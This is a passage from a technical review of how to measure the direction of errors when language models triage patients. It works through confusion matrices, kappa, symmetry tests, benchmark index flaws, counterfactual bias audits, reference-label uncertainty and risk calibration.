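| Observe at home | 11 | 51.5–87.9% |
| Routine outpatient visit | 14 | 78.6–88.1% |
| Emergency department now | 25 | 93.3–100% |

Of the 900 answers, 54 were too urgent and 44 were not urgent enough, but these similar totals hide a high rate of over-triage among people who could have stayed at home. Only five of the 450 answers about non-emergencies sent the patient to the emergency department, so at least 49 of the 54 over-triaged answers recommended seeing a doctor when home care was enough. These made up about a quarter of all answers about people who could have stayed at home. Claude Opus 4.8 made this error in 16 of its 33 answers about such people, although it also missed more emergencies than any other model, five of 75.

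Suppose that 60% of patients could stay at home, 30% needed an outpatient visit and 10% needed the emergency department. With the same error rates at each level, accuracy would fall to just under 80%. Around 15% of answers would be too urgent and 5% not urgent enough, so over-triage would be about three times as common as under-triage, even though the errors had looked balanced before. This ratio is rough because the error rate for home patients comes from only 11 vignettes.

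Other test sets are similarly weighted toward severe cases. Linzmayer and colleagues report that in the largest part of *AcuityBench*, 188 of the 250 cases with a single agreed level are emergencies, so a program that always answered D (emergency) would score 75% on those cases.

Some researchers try to limit the influence of the patient mix by giving every risk level equal weight. Zhou and Li, whose patient messages contained fewer emergencies than milder cases, used macro-F1 as their main measure. It combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each level, then averages the levels equally. This keeps a common level from dominating the score, but prevalence still affects it, because positive predictive value depends on how many patients of each kind are in the test. The share of patients at each true level who receive each label doesn't depend on prevalence, as long as patients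 at the same level are alike across settings, and a hospital can combine those shares with its own patient mix.

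## Finding the direction of error in a confusion matrix

Accuracy and kappa discard the direction of a model's errors, but anyone with the confusion matrix can recover it by simple arithmetic. Take again the invented model that sorted 200 patients into three risk levels:

| True level | Assigned low | Assigned medium | Assigned high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 35 | 7 | 140 |
| Medium | 2 | 28 | 20 | 50 |
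| High | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 36 | 200 |

### Working through the matrix

The first step is to compare the totals. The model labeled 36 patients high-risk and 100 low-risk, but the true counts were 10 and 140, so its labels skew toward higher risk.

Totals can reveal errors even when a study doesn't publish the full matrix. Zhou and Li report that GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B agreed on the label "urgent", the second-highest of four, for 66 patient messages. The test set contained only 37 urgent messages, so at least 29 of those shared labels had to be wrong, and 49 actually were. But a model whose totals match the correct ones may still be inaccurate, since its errors can cancel out.

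The next step is to divide the errors in each row by the row's total. In the invented example, the model rated 30% of low-risk patients too high, and it rated 40% of medium-risk patients too high and 4% too low. Under-assignment at the lowest level and over-assignment at the highest are best marked "not possible", because 0% would look like good performance.

The medium row is the most informative because a model can err in either direction there. This model made 20 errors upward and 2 downward in that row. If each error had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 8,000 tries. The comparison needs more care on a four-level scale. Level B has two levels above it and only one below, so a program guessing at random would over-assign B patients twice as often as it under-assigned them.

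Rows also show where errors are concentrated and how large they are. The version of Heerschap and colleagues' tool with added triage rules under-triaged 29.8% of all patients, but it put 45.1% of ESI level 1 patients at level 3 or lower, which is at least two levels too low. Zhu and colleagues separately count the patients whom a model rated at least one level too low, at least two levels too low, and so on. Their ranking of models changes with the threshold, so the model that under-triages most often isn't necessarily the one that makes the largest errors.

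The next step is to read down the columns, which give the positive predictive value of each label. For the invented model, this is 98% for "low", 44% for "medium" and 25% for "high". Real models can show a similar pattern. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B agreed that a message needed only self-care, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 26% when they agreed on "urgent". A clinic might reasonably rely on the self-care label and check every case labelled "urgent".

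To get the mean directed error, add up the levels by which the model was too high, subtract those by which it was too low, and divide by the number of patients:

(35 × 1 + 20 × 1 + 7 × 2 − 2 × 1 − 1 × 1) ÷ 200 = +0.33

Finally, compare the model with programs that ignore the patient altogether.

| Labelling rule | Accuracy | Mean directed error | High-risk patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 67.5% | +0.33 | 90% |
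| Always "low" | 70% | −0.35 | 0% |
| Always "medium" | 25% | +0.65 | 0% |
| Always "high" | 5% | +1.65 | 100% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | +0.65 | 33.3% |

Labeling every patient "low" would be more accurate than the model but would miss every high-risk patient. An error of +0.33 alone isn't evidence of caution, because random guessing would produce an error twice as large in this mostly low-risk population. The medium row is better evidence because random guessing would produce as many errors downward as upward there.

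Answers that fit no level need their own column, because a scoring program can easily count them as errors in one direction. *CARE-Bench* limited replies to 300 tokens (word fragments). Of the 538 answers from Mistral Large 3, 66 counted as under-triage and appeared incomplete. Some might have gone on to recommend more urgent care.

### What accuracy and kappa leave out

Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix reverses every error. For example, the 35 low-risk patients whom the model called medium become 35 medium-risk patients whom it called low.

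| Measure | Original matrix | Swapped matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Patients rated too high | 62 | 3 |
| Patients rated too low | 3 | 62 |
| Mean directed error | +0.33 | −0.33 |
| High-risk patients found | 9 of 10 | 9 of 36 |

The second model misses three-quarters of the high-risk patients, yet accuracy and kappa can't tell it from the first.

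Swapping the rows and columns doesn't change accuracy, because the correct answers lie on the diagonal, which stays in place. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises a one-level error by 1 and a two-level error by 4, whichever way the error goes. These penalties add up to 86 in the original matrix. If the model had assigned the same number of each label at random, they would add up to 202.8 on average. Kappa is therefore 1 − 86 ÷ 202.8, or 0.576. The swap changes neither sum, so kappa also stays the same.

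This symmetry suits kappa's original purpose, which was to measure agreement between two raters when neither is the standard for the other. But *The Prediction Advantage* (2017) argues that kappa is a problematic measure for classifiers because the classifier and nature "do not play symmetric roles".

Triage researchers still rely on weighted kappa. *A multi-national observational study on the concordance between the translational triage tool and routine ambulance triage* uses quadratic weights because calling a "red" patient "green" is worse than calling the same patient "yellow". It reports a kappa of 0.918 across Poland, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. This indicates close agreement, but it doesn't show whether the tool placed patients too high or too low when the two methods disagreed.

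In *Comment on Alquraini et al*, Mirhaghi (2015) argues that weighted kappa greatly understates disagreements by one category and overstates the reliability of triage scales when few patients are at the extremes. The first problem matters for language models because most of their over-triage is by one level.

However, researchers choose the weights. *Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability* (van der Wulp and van Stel, 2009) found that triage systems looked less reliable when the weights reflected how serious each error was. A researcher could also set a larger penalty for under-assignment than for over-assignment, which would give the swapped matrix a lower score than the original. But a single number would still mix the direction of the errors with their frequency, so the row rates are easier to interpret.

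### Tests of symmetry

If a model's errors had no overall direction, the matrix would be roughly symmetrical, with, for example, about as many low-risk patients labeled medium as medium-risk patients labeled low. Two standard tests measure how far a matrix departs from this pattern. The manual for the *symmetry* command in Stata, a statistics program, gives the formulas for both and applies them to a survey of 344 people's views on President Reagan's foreign policy before and after the Iran-Contra affair.

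Bowker's test compares each pair of mirror-image cells. It squares the difference between the two counts, divides by their sum and adds up the results:

| Pair of levels | Errors upward | Errors downward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 35 | 2 | 33² ÷ 37 = 29.4 |
| Low and high | 7 | 0 | 7² ÷ 7 = 7.0 |
| Medium and high | 20 | 1 | 19² ÷ 21 = 17.2 |
| Total | 62 | 3 | 53.6 |

With three pairs, a symmetrical process would give a total above 7.8 only about 5% of the time, so 53.6 is strong evidence of asymmetry. The boundary between low and medium accounts for more than half of that total.

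The Stuart-Maxwell test asks whether the true and assigned totals differ. Here the true totals minus the assigned totals are 40 for low, −14 for medium and −26 for high. The test has to allow for the fact that one error changes two totals at once. With three levels, it does this by multiplying each squared difference by the number of errors between the other two levels:

(21 × 40² + 7 × 14² + 37 × 26²) ÷ (37 × 7 + 37 × 21 + 7 × 21) = 50.7

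The 5% threshold is about 6.0, so the totals clearly differ.

Both tests would give the same values for the swapped matrix, because squaring removes the sign. They can show that the errors are unbalanced, but you have to check the counts to see in which direction. The Stuart-Maxwell test also treats the levels as unordered categories, as *Extending the Stuart-Maxwell Test to Account for Ordinal Category Levels* (2021) points out. Its result would not change if "low", "medium" and "high" were put in a different order.

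Stata offers a trend test that uses the order of the levels. With levels scored 1, 2 and 3 and no correction for small samples, it squares the sum of the directed errors, which is 66 here, and divides by the sum of their squares, 86. The result is 50.7, against a threshold of 3.8. In effect, the test checks whether the mean directed error is zero, and the sign of the sum gives the direction. The result depends on the scores chosen. In the manual's oestrogen example, replacing evenly spaced scores with the approximate doses changes the statistic from 14.43 to 11.19.

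A significant result from any of these tests does not show that a model is cautious. In this mostly mild population, a program that guessed at random, choosing each label equally often, would score about 61 on Bowker's test, higher than the model's 53.6. The tests also treat patients as independent. The psychiatric study gave each of its 112 vignettes to 15 chatbots, so a single badly written vignette could produce 15 similar errors. Applying a symmetry test to all 1,674 answers as if each came from a different patient would overstate the evidence.

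### Three models with different errors

The Nigerian benchmark *IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, July 2026) shows how much a headline safety score can leave out. It tested three models on 200 synthetic vignettes about feverish illnesses such as malaria, meningitis and sepsis. The vignettes were based on statistics from 19 primary health centres. For each one, the model had to choose whether the health centre should treat the patient, refer them to hospital the same day, or refer them immediately.

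The error counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Low cases rated too high (of 40) | Middle cases rated too high (of 60) | Middle cases rated too low (of 60) | Emergencies rated too low (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 19 | 51 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 9 | 34 | 21 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 2 | 0 | 29 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised every emergency but rated 70 of the 100 other cases too high. Its mean directed error is +0.33 if it raised all 19 low cases by one level, and +0.43 if it raised them all by two. Half of the vignettes are emergencies, so random guessing would give a mean error of −0.30. This upward error therefore can't come from guessing, whereas the +0.33 in the invented example could.

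Like Claude, Llama 3.3 70B got only five middle-level cases right, but its errors there went both ways, with 34 upward and 21 downward. Comparing these counts as Bowker's test does gives 13² ÷ 55 = 3.1, just below the threshold of 3.8 for a single pair. The figure for Claude is 40.2, so only Claude's errors at this level show a clear direction.

Llama 3.1 8B has the opposite problem. It moved 77 of the 100 emergencies down to same-day referral, yet it scored 100% on the safety measure that the first version of the benchmark used. Gabriel and Olawuyi call that measure lenient sensitivity:

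- Lenient sensitivity is the share of emergencies that the model did not send to the lowest level.
- Strict sensitivity is the share of emergencies that it sent to the highest level, which is the same as emergency sensitivity.

Llama 3.1 8B's strict sensitivity was 23%. The difference could be fatal for a patient with meningitis, since immediate referral means within an hour.

Lenient sensitivity can also count unreadable answers as safe. In the first version of *IyàwóBench*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) tested six models and gave all of them a perfect safety score. Two of them, Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 20B, were marked correct in only two and one of 200 cases respectively, because the scoring program could rarely find a level in their answers. Those unreadable answers counted as safe because they were not "treat here". Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues acknowledge that the perfect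 scores might partly reflect a tendency to escalate when in doubt, and that they did not measure over-referral.

Accuracy on this benchmark also depends on the set-up. Llama 3.3 70B scored 43% in the first version and 68% in the second on the same 200 vignettes. The second version used a different prompt and accepted more wordings for a level, so the increase may not reflect better triage.

### Problems with the benchmark's indices

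Gabriel and Olawuyi propose an Escalation Bias Index to measure over-triage, defined as the lenient sensitivity minus the share of low cases that the model correctly keeps at the lowest level. The index runs from −1 to +1, and they call a model with a score of zero perfectly balanced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 1.00 − 0.525 = 0.475, Llama 3.3 70B scores 0.225 and Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.05.

The model that under-triaged 77 emergencies is almost perfectly balanced by this measure. The index counts a downgraded emergency as a success unless it falls to the bottom level, and it leaves out the middle level, where Claude made most of its errors. Two of the paper's baselines, a program that always answers "refer now" and one that always answers "refer today", both score +1, although the second under-triages every emergency.

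The paper also defines three failure labels, and its table of results contradicts the definitions:

| Failure label | Definition | Models given the label | Models that meet the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Escalation Bias | Lenient sensitivity at least 95%, and at most 30% of low cases correct | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.3 70B | None |
| Systematic Downgrade Bias | Strict sensitivity below 50%, and more than 30 points below lenient sensitivity | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
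| Middle-Tier Instability | More than 60% of middle cases wrong, with upward and downward errors differing by less than 30% of middle cases | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |

Claude kept 52.5% of the low cases at the right level and Llama 3.3 70B kept 77.5%, so neither meets the first definition. According to the paper, all three models fall below the threshold for this label. Llama 3.3 70B recognised every emergency, so it can't have a downgrade bias either. Claude meets none of the definitions, so the claim that every model shows at least one formal failure is wrong. Claude still over-triaged more than either of the other models, so its lack of a formal failure reflects the definitions more than its performance.

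The cost results have a more serious problem. Gabriel and Olawuyi assign a cost to each kind of error and report the average cost per patient. In their "balanced" scenario, raising a low case by one level costs 1 and by two levels costs 3, while raising a middle case costs 2. Lowering a middle case costs 5, and lowering an emergency by one level costs 8 and by two levels costs 20.

A program that always answers "refer now" would raise 40 low cases by two levels and 60 middle cases by one. Its average cost would be

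(40 × 3 + 60 × 2) ÷ 200 = 1.20

Yet the paper ranks Llama 3.3 70B best in this scenario, with a cost of 1.86, followed by Claude at 1.91. If those figures were right, sending every patient to hospital immediately would have a lower cost than using either model.

The error counts give quite different costs. Claude's cost is between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on how many of the 19 low cases it raised went to the top level, and Llama 3.3 70B's is between 0.91 and 1.00. With these costs, both models beat the constant answer, and Claude ranks first instead of second.

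The paper also gives a puzzling cost of 1.33 for "always refer today" in a scenario where over-referral has a high cost. This program raises 40 low cases by one level and lowers 100 emergencies by one level. The printed costs are all whole numbers, so the result should be a multiple of 0.1.

These scenarios are sound in principle, since the best model depends on how serious each error is. But Gabriel and Olawuyi put the full cost matrices in an appendix, and readers should check whether those matrices reproduce the reported averages before using the rankings.

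The benchmark comes from a company with a stake in the results. According to the first version's competing-interest statement, it was built by the founder of Iyawo, a clinical platform that runs on Claude Sonnet. One author also set all the reference labels.

### Separate matrices for groups of patients

A model can over-triage one group of patients and under-triage another, and the errors can cancel out in a combined matrix. Separate matrices for each group, compared row by row, show these differences. Comparing overall over-triage rates can mislead, because one group may contain more mild cases. *CARE-Bench* splits its results by medical specialty and finds that better prompting helped broadly but left over-triage high in several specialties, especially respiratory and infectious diseases.

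Even within a row, groups may differ in ways that affect their care. For example, children who need an interpreter may arrive with different illnesses from those who don't. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* by changing the description of the same child. They took 352 records from a children's emergency department and asked ten open models for an ESI level for each. They then added one phrase, such as a note that the family needed an interpreter, and asked again. In the prompt, they told the models to ignore such details unless the details directly changed the clinical urgency.

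The results for Qwen2.5-7B show why direction matters. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Added information | Moved to a more urgent level | Moved to a less urgent level | Total changed (of 352) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 17 | 50 | 67 |
| Needs an interpreter | 60 | 31 | 91 |
| Stable housing | 2 | 64 | 66 |
| Unstable housing or homelessness | 55 | 9 | 64 |

The two housing notes changed almost the same number of answers, but in opposite directions. An audit that reported only how often the answer changed would have missed the difference in direction.

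The table also shows that a phrase with no apparent relevance can shift the labels. Adding that a child spoke English moved 50 answers toward less urgent care. The effect of needing an interpreter is therefore best measured against the English-speaking version as well as the original record.

An average can hide changes that cancel each other out. GPT-OSS-120B changed its answer in 40.75% of comparisons, to a more urgent level in 20.41% and a less urgent level in 20.34%, and its mean shift was less than one-hundredth of a level. The model gave identical answers when Aljohani and colleagues repeated the test five times, so random variation between runs doesn't explain these changes. They dropped MedGemma-4B-PT because it gave the same answer all five times for only 3.72% of cases.

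These shifts aren't necessarily errors, because Aljohani and colleagues compare each answer with the model's own earlier answer, not with the nurse's level. If Qwen2.5-7B first rated a child too urgently, a move to a less urgent level could be a correction. The audit shows that the model treats identical symptoms differently, but a separate confusion matrix for each added phrase is needed to show which description of the child gets the right level. Some phrases could also matter clinically. Adding concerns about a child's safety at home moved 33% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to a more urgent level, which a nurse might well defend.

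Training on triage records reduced the share of answers that the same model changed, across all the added phrases, from 16.02% to 5.27%. The trained model still moved every answer to a more urgent level when a note said the child was having a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore additions. Its answers were also steady on 245 handbook vignettes from outside the hospital, but that test may not be independent because the training data had included 245 vignettes of the same kind. When the added note described a busy night or weekend, which should not affect urgency, the trained model still moved 37 of the 352 children to a less urgent level and 10 to a more urgent one.

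## When the reference label is uncertain or too low

In a confusion matrix, an answer counts as an over-triage error whenever it is more urgent than the reference label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose a nurse places a patient at ESI level 3, a model given the nurse's notes assigns the more urgent level 2, and an hour later the patient is in intensive care. The model's answer still counts as an over-triage error.

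Wrong labels can also hide over-triage. If a hospital's nurses tend to assign triage levels that are too urgent, a model that copies them will look accurate, while a better model will seem to under-triage.

### Four kinds of reference label

| Reference | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Level chosen by the nurse or physician on duty | Whether the model agrees with current practice | Includes the staff's own errors and may depend on things they saw but didn't write down |
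| Expert panel | Whether a level is defensible given the information available at triage | Experts often disagree, especially about the middle levels |
| Level intended by a vignette's author | Whether the model reads the case as the author meant it | Other clinicians may read the case differently |
| The patient's later outcome | Whether the patient turned out to need urgent care | Depends on treatment and luck as well as on the risk at arrival |

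A reference label based on outcomes can be too low, because treatment can prevent the outcome that would have justified a high level. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may get adrenaline within minutes and go home the same evening. If a study counts only deaths and intensive care admissions, placing this patient at level 1 looks like over-triage.

Researchers can avoid this by counting the treatment itself as a sign of urgency, but the triage level may influence the treatment. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, suggest that poor sorting of low-risk patients may affect how many tests and treatments doctors order. A patient placed too high might therefore get extra tests, which would make the level look correct afterwards.

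Outcomes also don't reflect what was knowable when the decision was made. Sending ten patients to hospital may be the right decision even if each has only a 10% chance of needing emergency treatment, but a matrix based on outcomes would show about nine over-triage errors.

### Clinicians' labels in the psychiatric test

Some of the over-triage in the psychiatric test came from intended levels that clinicians considered too low. Weilnhammer and colleagues collected five to eight clinician ratings for each of the 112 vignettes and called a vignette clear if at least 75% of its raters chose the same level. On the 62 clear vignettes, 36.1% of the chatbots' answers (about 334) were too urgent compared with the intended levels, and 23.1% (about 214) were too urgent compared with the clinicians' levels.

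Nearly half of the drop came from five vignettes that the clinicians placed at level D and the author had placed lower. The chatbots answered D in 57 of the 75 trials with these vignettes. Under the clinicians' labels, those answers changed from over-triage errors to correct answers, and the other 18 became missed emergencies.

The intended level B was especially unreliable. Only 11 of the 28 level B vignettes had a clear clinician label, and five of those labels were C. Even GPT-5.4, which wrote the vignettes, chose level B for only two of the 28 when tested on them.

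Over-triage was still the main error after the rescoring, with 214 answers too urgent and 37 not urgent enough. It affected 39.6% of answers at level A, 71.1% at level B and 31.9% at level C, although the level B figure comes from only six vignettes.

Stronger evidence comes from vignettes on which the clinicians were split between two neighbouring levels, where Weilnhammer and colleagues accepted either level as correct. The clinicians were split between A and B on 14 vignettes, yet seven of the 15 chatbots chose C or D for at least five of the 14. A slightly low reference label can't explain these errors, because the chatbots went above both acceptable levels.

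The clinicians' labels have weaknesses too. Two clinicians rating the same vignette agreed 63.1% of the time, and agreement was lower for vignettes intended as B or C than for those intended as A or D. A clinician and a chatbot agreed nearly as often, 58.2% of the time. The clinicians read a short case summary instead of the patient's long message, and spent an average of less than two minutes on each summary. The records identify only one of the 50 clinicians as a psychiatrist, though they give no specific specialty for 38. Clinicians with little psychiatric experience might choose a higher level to be safe, so their labels aren't necessarily closer to the truth than the intended ones.

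### Cases on which physicians disagree

For some patients, no single level is a fair reference. Emergency physicians rated 667 *AcuityBench* cases, and Linzmayer and colleagues set aside 217 of them as ambiguous.

A case counted as ambiguous if the average disagreement score across all pairs of its physicians exceeded 0.75. A pair scored 0 if both physicians chose the same level, 1 if they were one level apart, 4 if they were two apart and 9 if they were three apart. If two physicians chose B and three chose C, six of the ten pairs differed by one level, which gives an average of 0.6, so the case counted as consensus. A case could be ambiguous only if at least two of its physicians were two or more levels apart, for example if one advised an appointment within weeks and another an immediate trip to the emergency department.

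Agreement on the ambiguous cases was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.041 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This figure is low partly because Linzmayer and colleagues selected the cases for disagreement. Across all 667 rated cases, alpha was 0.545, which better describes how much emergency physicians agree on cases like these.

The models' answers were more concentrated than the physicians'. Linzmayer and colleagues compared the distribution of each model's five answers to a case with the distribution of the physicians' ratings. Making the two match would require moving the model's answers by an average of 0.82 to 0.96 levels, depending on the model. Pooling the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this distance to 0.74.

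A physician asked the same question five times might give the same answer each time, so a model that does this isn't necessarily overconfident. But users can't tell from the repeated answer that another physician might choose a very different risk level.

Taking the middle rating of a panel does not settle such cases either. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings, asked it for a final level, and had a physician review 20 of the most disputed cases. The reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4's level in 10 cases and with the panel's middle rating in 6. These cases show that a panel's label can be a poor standard when its members disagree widely, but 20 cases are too few to show that GPT-5.4 judges better than a panel.

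### How often staff choose the wrong level

Estimates of human triage error vary widely depending on the patients studied and the reference label used. The first two rows below come from the same group of 21 Californian hospitals.

| Patients | Reference | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 million adult visits, 2016–2020 | Tests and treatments during the visit | 28.9% | 3.3% |
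| 5,929 visits for a brain bleed, a torn aorta or a major heart attack | The same | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| 96,071 visits in Brazil | Treating physician's level at the end of the visit | 17.1% in both directions combined | |

The first row is from Sax and colleagues, the second from *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, and the third from Hinson, Martinez and colleagues' *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (2018). The second row reverses the pattern of the first because it includes only patients who turned out to be seriously ill. Most of them belonged at the top of the scale, so staff had little room to overestimate their urgency.

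Even the 2.0% figure is doubtful, because two of the researchers reviewed a sample of records by hand and agreed with fewer than half of the over-triage labels. Many of the patients with these labels had correctly received level 1 but left for another ward or hospital before the emergency department gave the treatment that would have confirmed it. This problem could barely affect the 28.9% figure, because only 0.6% of the 5.3 million visits were at level 1.

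Sax and colleagues used definitions that can miss over-triage or exaggerate it. They counted a level 2 or 3 patient as over-triaged only if the visit used fewer than two types of resource. A patient who belonged at level 3 but received level 2 would therefore count as correctly triaged after a blood test and an X-ray. But an actively suicidal patient, who belongs at level 2, would count as over-triaged after seeing a psychiatrist and having only a blood test, because the records didn't reliably capture specialist consultations.

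These errors matter for tests of language models because many tests use the level that staff recorded as the reference. In the MIMIC-IV records, for example, the reference is the nurse's first assessment. Lee, Shang and colleagues point out in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (2026) that nobody has checked these labels in retrospect, so they may contain errors. Training a model on these labels teaches it to repeat any errors in them, and testing it against the labels gives it a higher score for doing so.

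In the Californian data, a model that assigned every patient the level Sax and colleagues considered correct would appear to under-triage 28.9% of patients and over-triage 3.3% when compared with the nurses' labels. If the nurses in MIMIC made similar errors, labels that were too low could explain only a small part of the 29.5% over-triage that Heerschap and colleagues measured. In the psychiatric test, by contrast, replacing the intended labels removed about a third of the over-triage on clear vignettes.

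Lee and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on both kinds of label. With a plain prompt, it over-triaged 35.2% of Korean patients and under-triaged 12.8% against expert-reviewed labels. Against the nurses' labels in MIMIC, it over-triaged 11.4% and under-triaged 31.8%. This reversal could occur if the nurses' labels were too high, but the two datasets also differ in country, triage scale and mix of patients. A fair comparison needs both kinds of label for the same patients.

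### Expert labels and outcomes in Hong Kong

Wong and Wong (2026) made such a comparison in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, using 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital in 2023. Hong Kong's triage scale runs from category 1, the most urgent, to category 5. Two senior triage nurses labelled each case from the information available at triage, without seeing the original category or what happened next, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.887.

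For the 226 patients with enough follow-up, Wong and Wong also defined three levels of severity based on outcomes. The highest included 13 patients with signs of life-threatening illness, such as very abnormal vital signs, emergency surgery or death during the hospital stay. The middle included 117 who needed substantial treatment or admission, and the lowest included the other 96.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3 with a plain prompt and with a retrieval system that added local guidelines and similar past cases. The first row of counts follows from the published percentages.

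| Error | Nurse on duty | DeepSeek-V3, plain prompt | DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 4 or 5 according to the experts, but placed higher (of 108) | Not reported | 30 | 17 |
| Lowest severity by outcome, but placed in categories 1–3 (of 96) | 18 | 30 | 19 |
| Middle or highest severity by outcome, but placed in category 4 or 5 (of 130) | 13 | 8 | 6 |

At the boundary between categories 3 and 4, the plain model placed 28% of patients too high according to the experts and 31% according to the outcomes. Because the two references give similar results, labels that were too low are unlikely to explain the model's over-triage there.

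The share of the plain model's most urgent labels that were correct depends on the reference. The model placed 86 patients in categories 1 and 2, and the experts agreed about 46 of them (53%). By outcome, 82 (95%) needed at least substantial treatment or admission, but only 13 (15%) had signs of life-threatening illness, the severity that Wong and Wong matched to those two categories. The nurses on duty also did poorly by this strictest standard, since only 13 of the 47 patients they placed in categories 1 and 2 had such signs.

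Wong and Wong describe both the expert labels and the outcomes as imperfect proxies for true severity. The doctors who decided on treatment and admission may also have known the original triage category. Even so, the comparison is more informative than either reference alone.

### Designing a better reference

A better test would start with several raters, ideally five or more, who read exactly what the model reads and don't know its answer or what happened to the patient. The researchers should keep every rating, because a single final label hides disagreement. They can then compare each rater with the rest of the panel the same way they compare the model. If individual physicians also rate patients as higher-risk than their colleagues do 20% of the time, an over-triage rate of 25% for the model looks much less alarming.

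Raters also need a way to say that two levels are acceptable. *AcuityBench* allows boundary labels such as "A or B", and 170 of its consensus cases have one. An answer counts as wrong only if it falls outside the pair, so the remaining errors are harder to attribute to the reference label. Gemini 2.5 Flash erred mostly upward, going above the pair in 12.4% of these cases and below it in 0.6%, while GPT-5-mini erred mostly downward, going above in 2.4% and below in 10.6%.

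However, boundary labels make a guess more likely to be right. On a four-level scale, a random answer is right half the time when two levels are acceptable. A model that always answered C would be right in every case labelled "B or C" or "C or D". Llama 3.3 70B, which often answers C, was right in at least 95% of cases in each of these groups but in only 12.9% of cases labelled "A or B". Researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for each pair of levels and leave out cases where the raters' answers are two or more levels apart.

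For real patients, outcomes can provide a second reference. The cases to examine first are those in which the model chose a higher level than the panel:

- If the patient did well without urgent treatment, both references suggest over-triage, although the patient may still have been at real risk on arrival.
- If the patient needed urgent treatment soon after arrival, the panel's label may have been too low, and someone should check whether the warning signs were already in the notes.

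Vignettes have no outcomes, so a test that uses only vignettes has to rely on its panel.

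## Checking stated probabilities and confidence against outcomes

If a model states patients' risks of some event as percentages, researchers can check them without first agreeing on each patient's correct risk level. They add up the stated risks of many patients and compare the total with the number of events that occurred. Few studies do this. According to *CURA* (2026), most research on predicting risk with clinical language models measures how well the models rank patients and pays little attention to calibration.

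### Stated risk and stated confidence

A model can state two different percentages for the same patient, one for the risk of an event such as a stroke and one for confidence in the risk label. If "high-risk" means a chance of stroke above 10%, a model could estimate the risk at 20% and report 95% confidence that the patient is high-risk.

Only the stated risk can directly show that a model overstates risk. Suppose a model predicts whether each of 200 patients will have a stroke, always with 90% confidence:

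| Prediction | Patients | Correct predictions | Strokes implied by the confidence | Actual strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 100 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| No stroke | 100 | 70 | 10 | 30 |

The model is overconfident by 20 percentage points in both rows, but it overstated the risk in the first and understated it in the second. Reporting only overconfidence doesn't distinguish these errors. With more than two risk levels, splitting the results by label isn't enough to distinguish them, because 90% confidence in level C doesn't show whether the other 10% belongs to B or to D. Ratings in words are even harder to check, and those in the psychiatric test were uninformative.

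### Predicted and observed risk

The simplest check compares the average stated risk with the share of patients who had the event. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk, and 100 of them have the event. The model predicted 200 events, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 100 ÷ 200 = 0.5. A ratio below 1 means the model overstated the risk. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap here, because a sample of this size puts the true rate between about 8% and 12%.

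An error of this size can change the label. If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for "high" is 16.7%. All 1,000 patients would get the high label because their stated risk is 20%, even though their actual risk of 10% is below the cut-off.

Halving every stated risk would fix the average in this example, but the same method could produce risks above 100% in a group whose risks were too low. Statisticians therefore correct the log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds:

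- A stated risk of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and ln(1/4) = −1.39.
- An observed risk of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and ln(1/9) = −2.20.

The correction shifts the log-odds by −0.81, which multiplies the odds by 4/9. A stated risk of 50% would become 31%, and 5% would become 2.3%. With two risk levels, correcting for a change in prevalence also shifts the log-odds by a constant.

When the stated risks differ between patients, researchers estimate the shift by fitting this equation to all the outcomes:

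log-odds of the event = *a* + log-odds of the stated risk

The number *a* is the calibration intercept, in the form used in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026). A negative value means the stated risks are too high on average, and a positive value means they are too low.

The calibration slope, *b*, shows whether the stated risks are spread too widely or too narrowly:

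log-odds of the event = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the stated risk

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme, with the highest too high and the lowest too low. A slope above 1 means they are too close to the average.

The intercept in the second equation can mislead. A model's predicted risks may be correct around 12%, where the log-odds are −2, but too extreme elsewhere, with a slope of 0.5. The intercept must then be −1, because −1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −2. A reader could mistake this for a large overstatement of risk, even though the predictions near 12% are correct. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) treats a negative intercept from this equation as a sign of overprediction, which is safe only when the slope is close to 1.

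### Reliability curves and expected calibration error

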